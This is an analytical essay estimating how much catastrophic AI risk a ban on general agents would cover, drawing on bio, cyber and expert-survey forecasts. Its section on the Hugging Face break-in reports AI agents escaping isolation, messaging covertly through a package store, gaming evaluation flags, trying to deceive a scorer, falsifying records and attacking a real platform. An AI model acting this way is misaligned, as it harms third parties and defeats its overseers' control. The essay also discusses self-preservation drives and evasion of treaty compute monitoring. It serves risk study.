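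| Contest essay, 2023 | Existential catastrophes, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 49% | Up to 100% |
| Contest essay, 2023 | All catastrophes, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 35% | Up to 100% |
| *My AI Opinions*, 2026 | Elimination of humanity or permanent loss of its potential | At least 45% | Up to 100% |

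## How much misuse, accident and structural risk depends on general agents?

None of the people who divided their own estimates said how much risk narrow AI would pose if nobody built general agents. That estimate matters little for misalignment, since a takeover needs a general agent almost by definition. But it would largely determine how much misuse, accident and structural risk depends on general agents. The ban does not cover any catastrophe that could happen with narrow tools, or with general systems that only answer questions.

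### Biological attacks

Language models and specialised biology software would help different attackers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises the views of more than 50 experts who met in Washington in June 2025. Several expected language models to give knowledge and troubleshooting help to people with little training. Others worried more about biological design tools, which could let people who are already experts attempt things they could not do before. *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, by Smith, Rose and colleagues, describes AI biology tools as "narrow but highly capable", so a ban on general agents would not cover them.

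The most useful numbers on language models come from a July 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models could match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. If these annual risks stayed the same for ten years, the total risks would be about 3% and 14%. The higher annual estimate is five times the lower one, so by the formula (R − 1)/R, with R = 5, 80% of the higher estimate depends on language models.

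Dependence on general agents could be much lower than 80%, because the test consists of questions, and the ban would allow a model that only answers them. It could also be higher. The 0.3% is for all human-caused epidemics, including attacks that involve no AI and perhaps laboratory leaks, which a follow-up study by the same institute counts as human-caused. None of that is AI risk. Suppose narrow biology tools account for 0.1 of the 0.3 points, and the other 0.2 have nothing to do with AI. The AI risk is then 1.3 points, of which language models contribute 1.2. The result depends on how much of the 1.2 an attacker could get from answers alone:

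| Part of the language models' 1.2 points that needs only answers | Dependence on general agents |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| Half | 46% |
| Three quarters | 23% |

Nobody seems to have estimated how much misuse, accident and structural risk depends on general agents. In the case of misuse, an agent could order materials, run software and keep a long project on track, but much of what a novice lacks is advice, which doesn't require an agent.

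Safeguards can lower language models' share of the risk as well as the risk itself. In another scenario, AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus, and the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also took measures against jailbreaking (tricking a model into answering forbidden requests) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Compared with the 0.3% baseline, language models account for 76% of the 1.25% risk and 25% of the 0.4% risk. The 25% is probably too low, because screening would also stop some attackers who don't use AI. If screening alone cut the baseline to 0.2%, language models would account for half of the remaining 0.4%. Either way, a ban would cover less misuse where safeguards already work.

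The median forecaster expected models to pass the virology test after 2030, but Forecasting Research Institute researchers found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Now that a model has passed, the conditional forecast, taken literally, puts the risk at about 1.5% a year.

Later forecasts were much lower. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters about a trial by the nonprofit Active Site. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those who had only the internet, 6.6% completed the three core tasks, compared with 5.2% of those who also had language models, a difference that chance could easily explain. The median forecasts had been 12% without the models and 27% with them. After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their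 median estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

So the models could answer virologists' questions without making novices competent in a laboratory. However, the trial used models from the summer of 2025, and today's are far more capable. Parry and colleagues also considered a better result, in which a quarter of novices succeeded with language models and only a twentieth without them. The median forecast would then be 0.7%, and about 57% of that would depend on the models. People with some laboratory training, whom the trial didn't test, may gain more than novices do.

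The number of narrow tools keeps growing. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, reports a count of 1,107 AI biology tools in 76 countries. Developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* summarises an assessment of 57 leading tools that rated 13 of them red, for high concern, and 15 amber, for a case-by-case check. According to the review, 61.5% of the potentially dangerous tools were fully open-source, which would be 8 of the 13 rated red. Anyone can download those 8, and a narrow-only regime would have no reason to restrict them.

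It is less clear whether an attacker could use narrow biology tools without a general agent. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an association of AI companies, argues that agents and biology tools together pose greater risks than either does alone. Many of the tools are hard to use because a person has to choose the right one for the task, prepare the data, write scripts and interpret technical output. An agent could do much of this. According to the brief, agents might also use published papers and open-source code to recreate tools whose makers restrict access. If so, some of the risk that seems to come from narrow tools also depends on general agents, and a ban on general agents would cover it.

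The experts who could do the most damage need help from general agents least. A well-funded state laboratory, for example, can hire people to run its software. If such groups would cause the very largest epidemics, biological misuse could depend less on general agents as the threshold of harm rises from 100,000 deaths towards extinction. The decrease may be small, because the Frontier Model Forum thinks that agents would help experts too, by finding designs they would miss and coordinating complicated work.

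### Cyberattacks

No comparable forecast exists for cyberattacks, but Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) offer a way to build one in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They multiply four quantities: the number of attackers, the number of attacks each attempts per year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage from each success. They first estimate these for attackers who use little or no AI, then ask experts how much language models would change each one.

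That separates the risk that language models add from the risk that existed before, but separating general agents from specialised hacking tools would take a third set of estimates. Suppose attackers without AI do $100 million of damage a year, and general agents double the number of attackers, double the attempts each one makes and raise the success rate by half. Damage then rises sixfold to $600 million. If specialised tools alone would only raise the success rate by half, damage without general agents would be $150 million. AI adds $500 million, of which $450 million depends on general agents, so dependence is 0.9. If specialised tools alone could raise the damage to $350 million, dependence would be 0.5.

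The higher value seems more plausible for complicated attacks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without human direction. They found login credentials exposed on the internet, found previously unknown flaws in the platform's software, combined several of them and moved from server to server. A specialised scanner might find one such flaw, but the agents also read a research paper, wrote their own tools and divided the work among themselves, which takes more than hacking skill.

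Someone could still train a system only to hack and let it act on its own. It would be a narrow agent, like a driving system, so a narrow-only regime would permit it unless another law forbade it. It is uncertain how well it would work without broad knowledge, because a hacker needs to understand whatever kind of system it attacks. Simple attacks such as mass fraud need less understanding, and narrow tools already work for those.

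### Accidents

Narrow systems can fail in power plants, vehicles and weapons, and such failures have killed people. But to cause a catastrophe, a narrow system has to control something that can do catastrophic damage. An automated nuclear warning or launch system, however simple its software, is far more dangerous than a grid controller because of what people have connected to it.

Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* lists several ways in which human decisions about AI could destroy civilisation, including a cascading collapse of infrastructure and an unintended war started by military systems that miscalculate. Martin had access to what respondents to Clarke and colleagues' survey wrote about their "other" scenarios, several of which concerned automated infrastructure or AI systems that interact badly. These are mostly accidents or structural failures, and some could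 happen with narrow AI. However, Martin gives scenarios rather than real cases, and rates this kind of decay as likely but with no obvious path to existential catastrophe.

A failure becomes much worse when many systems share it. Suppose ten power grids each have a controller with a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If the controllers fail independently, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is one in a hundred billion billion. If they all run on the same model and the 1% is the chance of a fault in that model, the chance is 1%. This makes general models more worrying, because companies build many products on a few of them. In one of Martin's scenarios, a computer virus exploits weaknesses in language models throughout banking, health care and defence. But a shared narrow model creates the same danger, for example if all ten grids buy the same controller from one supplier.

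The definition of an accident also limits how much accident risk depends on general agents. Harm from unintended goals counts as misalignment, so a general agent causes an accident only when it blunders, such as by deleting the wrong database or misunderstanding an order. An agent with wide powers could blunder on a large scale, but narrow systems have controlled dangerous machinery for much longer.

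### The break-in at Hugging Face

Some real events involve more than one source of risk. The break-in at Hugging Face began with ExploitGym, a test OpenAI was using to measure its models' hacking skills. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. Many of the tasks were impossible because the flaw offered no way in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another.

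METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had tried to isolate from one another found a way to leave messages in a shared store of software packages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face. For the investigation, METR, which evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research and relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts.

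Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags by cheating. But they believed an automated scorer would check how they had got the flags, so they looked for ways to deceive it and hoped that data on Hugging Face would show how it worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't make that check, so the agents had nothing to gain from the attack. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating.

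This could be classed as an accident, because nobody at OpenAI wanted it, the company had unknowingly set impossible tasks, and faulty isolation let the agents out. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) files his posts about it under "accidental-cyberattacks". An earlier episode fits the definition of an accident better. On 4 July, the agents used the software store so heavily that it broke down, although there is no sign that any of them was trying to cause an outage.

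The case for counting the attack as misalignment is stronger. The agents pursued a goal their developers hadn't given them, knew they were going beyond their instructions, and tried to falsify records of what they had done. OpenAI calls their actions misaligned, and found that its training had rewarded some earlier cheating. One of the investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

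The incident can also be read structurally, by looking at why the tests were still running. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. Another team had noticed agents using the message board a month before that. Anthropic and Meta later said their models had also hacked real systems during testing, which suggests the problem is wider than one company. But missed warnings can come from poor communication as easily as from competition. OpenAI says the people who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board, and none of these accounts shows that staff kept going to beat a rival.

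If we classify by the last step before the harm, the break-in was misalignment. The ban would cover it under any of the three headings, since the attackers were general agents. But when coverage is calculated by source, the choice of heading can change the result if the dependence values stay fixed. Suppose a forecaster has 10 points of risk, 5 from misalignment with a dependence of 1 and 5 from accidents with a dependence of 0.2. Coverage is (5 + 1)/10, or 60%. If the forecaster reclassifies 2 of the misalignment points as accidents, because they come from events like this one, and keeps the dependence of accidents at 0.2, coverage falls to (3 + 1.4)/10, or 44%, although the ban would cover the same events. Because the broader definition of accidents includes more events that depend on general agents, the forecaster has to raise the dependence of accidents to 3/7, or about 0.43, to keep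 coverage at 60%.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control of the future without any AI system seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests largely because they need people to function. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending, which most people fund by working, makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments need citizens as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, which has given them reasons to educate people and extend their rights. Even harmful ideologies have needed living followers, which has limited the harm they could do.

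AI that replaces human work and thought would remove those limits. A company that insisted on human oversight would lose business to faster competitors. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to voters, while AI gave it more influence over what they believed. Companies could use their growing wealth to shape both the laws and public opinion, so each change would make the others harder to reverse. Even if AI systems never conspired or disobeyed their owners, people might lose their power while remaining comfortable. In the worst version, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford to live.

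The argument depends on AI replacing labour broadly. Kulveit and colleagues point out that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving, washing clothes and arithmetic, and that people moved into more complex work. They expect AI to be different because it could do the new work as well. Narrow AI would mostly continue the old pattern. In the simple economic model they present, wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. A narrow-only regime might keep the economy in the stage where wages still rise, unless developers built separate narrow systems for a large share of all jobs.

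Chin describes a similar causal chain, in which AI spreads through the economy and displaces workers, and people who can no longer earn a living lose their independence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this family of scenarios and notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This criticism supports the case for a ban, because if gradual disempowerment requires AI to keep improving until it can do nearly everything, stopping at narrow AI would prevent it.

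The cultural part of the argument depends less on general agents. Recommendation algorithms are narrow, and they already influence what people watch and believe. Chatbots that serve as friends or therapists are general, but many of them only talk and don't act as agents. Kulveit and colleagues worry about both. A ban on general agents would still allow recommendation algorithms and chatbots that only talk, so people could still use AI in ways that weaken their culture, though those who kept their jobs and votes would have a better chance of correcting the damage.

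### War, surveillance and concentrated power

Other structural risks depend much less on general agents. Martin considers war the greatest danger from human decisions about AI, because wars have clear routes to mass destruction and technology has often made them worse. He lists eight kinds of weapon that AI might improve. Narrow AI could be enough for autonomous drones and automated command systems, and for part of the danger from biological weapons and cyberattacks, as described above. Much faster weapons research would probably need general agents that do the work of scientists. So would advanced nuclear arms, nanoweapons and weapons in orbit, which Martin places furthest in the future.

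Surveillance needs very little generality. Governments already use narrow software to recognise faces and track phones. Martin describes how a state might introduce strict surveillance to stop people from misusing dangerous AI, and then never give it up. He thinks a permanent global dictatorship is unlikely, but he presents his ratings as first impressions.

However, Kulveit and colleagues note that even autocrats depend on some popular support or acquiescence. A regime with general agents could ignore its people more completely, and for longer, than one with only surveillance software. Concentrated wealth works similarly. A company can dominate a market with narrow products, but it would need general agents to do without most of its workers.

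Nobody has put probabilities on these routes in a way that would settle how much they depend on general agents. Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method works for diffuse risks such as disruption of the labour market. The best available approach is to weight the two groups by their share of structural risk. Suppose gradual disempowerment has a dependence of 0.95, and war, surveillance and concentrated power together have a dependence of 0.2. The overall dependence is then about 0.28 if gradual disempowerment makes up a tenth of structural risk (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.2), and about 0.88 if it makes up nine tenths.

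### Low and high values for dependence

The values in the table below are assumptions. The evidence supports a range for each source, but no survey has measured any of them.

For misalignment, the dependence on general agents is 1, assuming the catastrophe is a takeover. This slightly overstates how much risk the ban would remove. In Clarke and colleagues' survey, easily measured goals made up about 18 of the 50 points for misalignment, and if half of that could happen with narrow AI, the dependence would be 0.82. If the threshold for catastrophe were $100 billion in damage, 1 would be too high.

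Based on the biological forecasts, the share of misuse risk that depends on general agents could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9, mainly because nobody knows how much an attacker could do with an AI's answers alone. Complicated cyberattacks probably belong near the top of that range. Drone attacks and repression that relies on surveillance software belong near the bottom. A range of 0.3 to 0.8 leaves out the most extreme combinations.

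Accidents get the lowest values because narrow systems already control dangerous machinery, and because the worst failures of general agents are counted as misalignment instead. The high value of 0.6 is reasonable if banks, hospitals and armies all rely on a few general agents, or if catastrophe is defined as something close to extinction, which few failures of narrow systems could cause.

Structural risk has the widest range, 0.3 to 0.9, which is the rounded result of the weighting above. The value a person chooses within that range should depend mostly on whether they fear the replacement of human labour more than war.

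| Source of risk | Low dependence | High dependence | What would justify the low value | What would justify the high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 1 | 1 | The catastrophe is a takeover | The catastrophe is a takeover |
| Misuse | 0.3 | 0.8 | Answers and narrow tools are enough for most attackers | Most attackers need an agent to plan and carry out the work |
| Accidents | 0.2 | 0.6 | Most disasters start in grids, vehicles and weapons with narrow software | Critical services share a few general agents |
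| Structural risk | 0.3 | 0.9 | War, surveillance and concentrated power dominate | The replacement of human labour dominates |

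## How far does the share move with one's view of where AI risk comes from?

Someone who fears that AI systems will escape human control weights the four sources of risk very differently from someone who fears terrorists with AI tools. With the dependence ranges drawn from the evidence on pathogens, cyberattacks and lost jobs, a ban on general agents could cover from 40% to 96% of the risk, depending on the view. For anyone who doesn't expect most of the risk to come from misalignment, the uncertainty about dependence matters at least as much as the choice of view.

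### Four views and the best case for each

Many of the clearest arguments come from a 2023 debate that the Forecasting Research Institute organised between people worried about AI and sceptics. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, quotes both sides at length.

The case for fearing uncontrolled agents starts with what AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with almost any goal to pursue the same sub-goals, such as gaining resources and staying in operation. A system built to prove theorems and one built to make money could both use more computers, and neither can do its work once somebody switches it off. A system could therefore harm people without wishing to. One worried participant added that limits on some systems don't solve the problem, because sooner or later somebody will give a highly capable system an open-ended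 goal, and systems too limited to be dangerous won't be able to stop that one.

Worrying about people misusing AI doesn't require a theory of what goals AI systems will have, because some people already want to kill many others and lack the means. A sceptic in the debate expected AI to give individuals and small groups immense power, and so to raise the risk of catastrophe this century much as nuclear weapons did in the last. Solving alignment would not remove this danger, since an obedient system can carry out a murderer's instructions. Another sceptic imagined a world in which most advanced AI is aligned and a single angry person still releases a self-spreading AI virus.

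If the danger comes from competition and lost bargaining power, a catastrophe requires neither malicious people nor disobedient AI. Kulveit and colleagues' argument about gradual disempowerment is the most developed version of this view. Its strength is that it would apply even if engineers solved alignment and the police caught every terrorist, because companies and governments would still have reasons to replace the people they now depend on. An AI expert quoted in Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) thought the top misconception about catastrophic risk was that it stems from rogue AI, when slow harms such as inequality and more frequent military confrontation could add up to a catastrophe.

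Competition also makes the other dangers worse. The median worried participant in the 2023 debate would have raised their estimate of existential catastrophe from 25% to 40% if two major powers went to war by 2030. But under the last-step rule, a takeover that followed such a war would count as misalignment. Anyone who gives structural risk a large weight must therefore expect many catastrophes whose last step involves neither misuse nor a faulty system.

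People who consider catastrophic risk small usually point to the number of things that would have to go wrong. Somebody must build a capable enough system, it must acquire dangerous goals, society must fail to respond, and the system must then manage to kill people in even the remotest places. Multiplying several modest probabilities gives a tiny one. Sceptics in the debate also recalled earlier alarms that had seemed well reasoned but came to little, such as the population bomb and the Y2K computer bug. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) summarises Yann LeCun's argument on Lex Fridman's podcast that personal AI assistants will block manipulative AI much as spam filters block junk mail, and that breakthroughs will spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

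The worried participants reversed the chain of steps. They argued that humanity survives only if many things go right, so multiplying the probabilities gives a low chance of survival. One of them called the two styles "default-success" and "default-failure" reasoning. Both use the same arithmetic, but the answer depends on which outcome a person thinks needs explaining.

### Tools and agents in Field's survey

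Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 responded. About 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. They rated nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), five of which fell into two groups:

| Statement | Agree | Mean, safety researchers | Mean, academics | Mean, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
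| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

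People who agreed with one of the top three statements tended to agree with the other two, and Field calls this view "AI as a controllable tool". The last two statements belong to the opposite view, "AI as an uncontrollable agent".

These are groups of beliefs more than groups of people. Field linked two statements if experts' answers to them had a correlation of at least 0.25, which is modest, and the paper doesn't count how many experts hold each view. The views also overlap. If 77% think researchers should be concerned and 43% think the risks are overstated, at least 20% must think both, which is coherent if they consider the risk real but exaggerated in headlines.

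None of the nine statements mentioned misuse or structural risk, so the survey could hardly have found groups of respondents focused on either. These risks came up only in the written comments, where one respondent's most pressing worry was corporations using AI unethically. Clarke and colleagues' survey of safety researchers offers better evidence of such groups, since some of its respondents attributed most of the risk to war or to misuse.

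*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) links the tool view to low probabilities of an AI catastrophe and the agent view to high ones. The link is plausible, but Field's statements measured agreement, not probability. Someone could see AI purely as a tool and still expect a tyrant to cause a catastrophe with it.

Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. Some 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence. Of those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off AIs that misbehave, compared with 41% of the rest. But the causation could run the other way, since worried people have more reason to read about safety. Field also had each respondent read a short passage, usually a warning about AI or technology, and opinions hardly changed.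 However, a few minutes of reading is a weak test, much weaker than the 2023 debate.

### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read background material, argued on a forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

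The study's participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this more narrowly than usual, as extinction or a collapse that leaves fewer than a million people, or almost no economy, for a million years.

| | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

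The concerned group's median forecast ended more than 160 times higher than the sceptics', although the most worried sceptic and the least worried member of the concerned group nearly agreed. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI, which had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. The sceptics had done 80 hours of work, and Rosenberg and colleagues found that both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so unfamiliarity can't explain the sceptics' low forecasts.

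Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary disagreed about what to conclude. One pointed out that the concerned side has to make long arguments because it predicts a break with the past, while sceptics can point to history. Another accepted this but didn't think it was an excuse, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. This commenter took the failure to persuade people with good forecasting records as a strong sign that the concerned side's argument isn't good enough.

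Surprisingly, the two groups agreed that very capable AI was coming. The median concerned participant gave an 88% chance that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 90%. They disagreed about what would follow:

- how long AI would take to far surpass people at everything that matters
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction
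- whether killing every last person would stay difficult even for an advanced AI
- how well society would respond to the danger

The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Their estimates of the chance of a wider set of very bad outcomes over a thousand years were close, at 40% and 30%. So part of the dispute is about timing, and a narrow-only regime that lasted for centuries would look more useful to the sceptics than their figures for 2100 suggest.

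The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their forecasts closer together. The best they found was an evaluator such as METR concluding that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. Learning whether this had happened would, on average, reduce the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. If it had happened, the median sceptic's forecast would rise tenfold, but only to 1%. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is closer to the real-world demonstration that sceptics wanted than anything they had seen in 2023. It may not have changed many minds, because the evaluator would also have to conclude that models can copy themselves and evade shutdown.

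Each side trusted its own experts. If three of five well-known alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. Koçak and colleagues found a similar pattern in public debate when they used language models to compare 9,182 pairs of opposing arguments about existential risk from the same podcast. The speakers mostly agreed about present facts but disagreed about forecasts and what causes what. Learning more about today's AI may therefore do little to settle the weights.

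### How the two groups divided the risk

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100 in each of three ways. The median answers come close to a measurement of how the weights differ between camps:

| Route to extinction by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI causes it intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| Powerful AI causes it by accident or as a side effect | 3% | 0.01% |
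| People use powerful AI to cause it intentionally | 0.5% | 0.03% |

Intentional action by AI makes up 77% of the concerned group's total risk estimate (12/15.5) and a third of the sceptics' (0.02/0.06). Misuse makes up 3% of the concerned group's total and 50% of the sceptics'. The sceptics gave lower estimates for every source of risk, but they mostly doubted that AI systems would act against people. The two groups' estimates differ by a factor of several hundred for that risk and by a factor of less than 20 for misuse.

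These shares come from adding medians across 11 people per group, and the sceptics' numbers are small enough for rounding to matter. The sorting is also imperfect, since one of the study's examples of accidental extinction is a profit-maximising AI that makes the planet uninhabitable, which is misalignment by the definitions used here. Counting the whole accidental category as misalignment would raise misalignment's share to 97% for the concerned group and 50% for the sceptics.

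The table omits AI takeovers that leave people alive. One concerned participant lowered their forecast from 65% to 55% after deciding that an AI might take control without killing everyone, at least at first, and gave that outcome about 10%. Such a takeover would be an existential catastrophe under the usual definition, so the table probably understates misalignment's share.

The sceptics were sometimes more pessimistic than the concerned group about less extreme outcomes. They gave a 4% chance, compared with the concerned group's 2%, that by 2100 people would use AI to make life miserable for most of humanity, for example through a global surveillance state.

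### What each view implies for coverage

The next table shows roughly how a person with each view might divide catastrophic risk. The weights are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The mixed view gives misalignment half of the risk, as the median safety researcher did in Clarke and colleagues' survey. The coverage ranges use the low and high dependence values from the table at the end of the previous section.

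| Where the danger mainly comes from | Misalignment | Misuse | Accidents | Structural risk | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled agents | 80% | 10% | 2% | 8% | 86% to 96% |
| A mixture | 50% | 20% | 5% | 25% | 65% to 92% |
| People armed with AI | 20% | 50% | 10% | 20% | 43% to 84% |
| Competition and lost bargaining power | 15% | 20% | 10% | 55% | 40% to 87% |

For people armed with AI, the full calculation with the low dependence values is:

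(0.20 × 1) + (0.50 × 0.3) + (0.10 × 0.2) + (0.20 × 0.3) = 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.43

With the high values it is:

(0.20 × 1) + (0.50 × 0.8) + (0.10 × 0.6) + (0.20 × 0.9) = 0.20 + 0.40 + 0.06 + 0.18 = 0.84

The table has no row for the view that AI risk is small overall, because that view concerns the total risk, not how it is divided among sources. The 2023 sceptics' answers give one possible division, with a third of the risk from misalignment, half from misuse and a sixth from accidents. Coverage is then 52% to 83%. The concerned group's answers give 82% to 92%. Both ranges may be too low for the question as asked, since all three routes to extinction involved "powerful AI". If that AI is also an agent, a ban on general agents would cover all three.

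For someone who thinks most AI risk comes from misalignment, the arguments about pathogens and surveillance change the result by only about 10 points. Whether misalignment really has a dependence of 1 matters more. If narrow AI caused half of the easily-measured-goals scenario, the dependence would be 0.82 and coverage would fall to between 71% and 82%.

For everyone else, dependence matters at least as much as the weights. Switching from the misuse view to the competition view changes coverage by only 3 points, whether dependence is low or high. Moving from the low dependence values to the high ones changes coverage by 41 points under the misuse view and by 47 under the competition view. The much larger switch from the uncontrolled-agents view to the competition view lowers coverage by 46 points if dependence is low, but by only 10 if it is high.

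Two people with the same weights can therefore reach opposite conclusions about a ban. Suppose both attribute 55% of the risk to structural causes. For someone who mainly fears the replacement of human labour, structural risk has a dependence of 0.9 and coverage is 73% to 87%. For someone who mainly fears war and surveillance, the dependence is 0.3 and coverage is 40% to 54%. Similarly, for someone who attributes half of the risk to misuse, coverage is 68% to 84% if most attackers need an agent to do the work, and 43% to 59% if answers and narrow tools are enough. Asking people whether they worry more about misalignment, misuse or structural risk does not reveal these differences.

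If misalignment risk depends entirely on general agents, then within these ranges anyone who attributes at least 38% of the total risk to misalignment gets a coverage above one half, however they divide the rest. Below 38%, whether coverage exceeds one half can depend on the other values.

Nobody knows enough to justify a single figure, such as the midpoint of 64% for people armed with AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advises policymakers to ask separately how strong the evidence is that an AI risk will occur and how strong the evidence is that it will not. The same two questions apply to dependence, and so far neither has a precise enough answer.

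### A large share of a small risk

Coverage is a proportion, so it doesn't show how much risk there is to cover. One person might put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and think a narrow-only regime would cover 90% of it, while another puts the risk at 20% and coverage at 40%. The regime would cover 0.09 percentage points of risk by the first person's estimates and 8 points by the second's, which is nearly 90 times as much even though the share is less than half as large.

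The ban would also leave 12 points of the second person's risk estimate uncovered, compared with 0.01 points of the first person's. Someone with a high estimate and low coverage therefore has a strong reason to consider a ban and an even stronger reason to want other policies too.

The groups in the 2023 debate differ far more in their estimates of total risk than in the share a ban would cover. Applying the coverage ranges above to their final medians gives a covered risk of 16 to 18 percentage points for the concerned group and 0.06 to 0.10 for the sceptics. If the sceptics adopted the concerned group's weights but kept their own total, the ban would still cover at most 0.11 points. Disagreement about the size of the risk can therefore matter much more to whether a ban is worthwhile than disagreement about where the risk comes from.

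A small number of percentage points isn't necessarily negligible. If the catastrophe is extinction, 0.09 percentage points means an expected loss of about 7 million lives out of 8 billion. Several of the sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high. One saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity dies, since both were far above what people should accept.

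## How much of the covered risk would actually be removed?

If general agents account for 70% of the catastrophic risk from AI, a ban that nobody broke and that had no side effects would remove 70% of it. A real ban would remove less. (It could do better only indirectly, for example if inspectors who were tracking AI chips also caught somebody training a dangerous biology model.) A more realistic figure needs some further quantities:

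risk removed = (coverage × fraction of the covered risk that the ban prevents) − (risk the ban adds + protection it gives up)

With 70% coverage and 60% prevention, the ban removes 42% of the original AI risk before side effects are subtracted. A forecaster who started with a 10% risk would then be left with 5.8%. If the side effects added half a percentage point, or 5% of the original risk, the net reduction would be 37%.

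The 60% is invented, and any such figure is an average over very different dangers. Suppose the 70% consists of 50 points of misalignment risk, 15 of misuse risk and 5 of structural risk. A ban that prevented 70% of the misalignment risk, 30% of the misuse risk and 50% of the structural risk would remove 35 + 4.5 + 2.5 = 42 points, the same as 60% of 70.

### Evasion

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes a detailed plan for detecting violations. The plan relies on frontier models needing thousands of expensive, specialised chips to train. Within 120 days, countries would have to put every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in a declared facility. Inspectors could watch these facilities with tamper-proof cameras, measure their power use and rerun some of the work to check that operators had described it honestly. The treaty body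 would track new chips from the factory onwards.

Inspectors could also interview researchers who used to work on forbidden topics and track where they work now. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum. If the treaty's council, initially the United States and China, agreed that a site looked suspicious, the host country would have 24 hours to open it. Both countries would also run their own checks, since neither would rely on the other's assurances.

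Small clusters are the hardest to find. Scher and colleagues expect a data centre with 100,000 chips to be easy to detect and one with 10,000 probably easy, but they are unsure about 1,000 and think that anything below 100 could be quite difficult. By their figures, 16 chips would take two years to reach the forbidden 10^24 operations, and 100 chips would take 117 days. They didn't expect a model trained with that many operations to be dangerous with the algorithms of 2025.

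Better algorithms would change that by reducing the computation needed for a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that this requirement falls threefold every year. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues on what might follow human-level AI, also cites a newer estimate of about sixfold. A model that takes 10^24 operations today would take fewer than 10^22, the level below which the treaty requires no approval, after a little over four years at the slower rate and about two and a half at the faster one.

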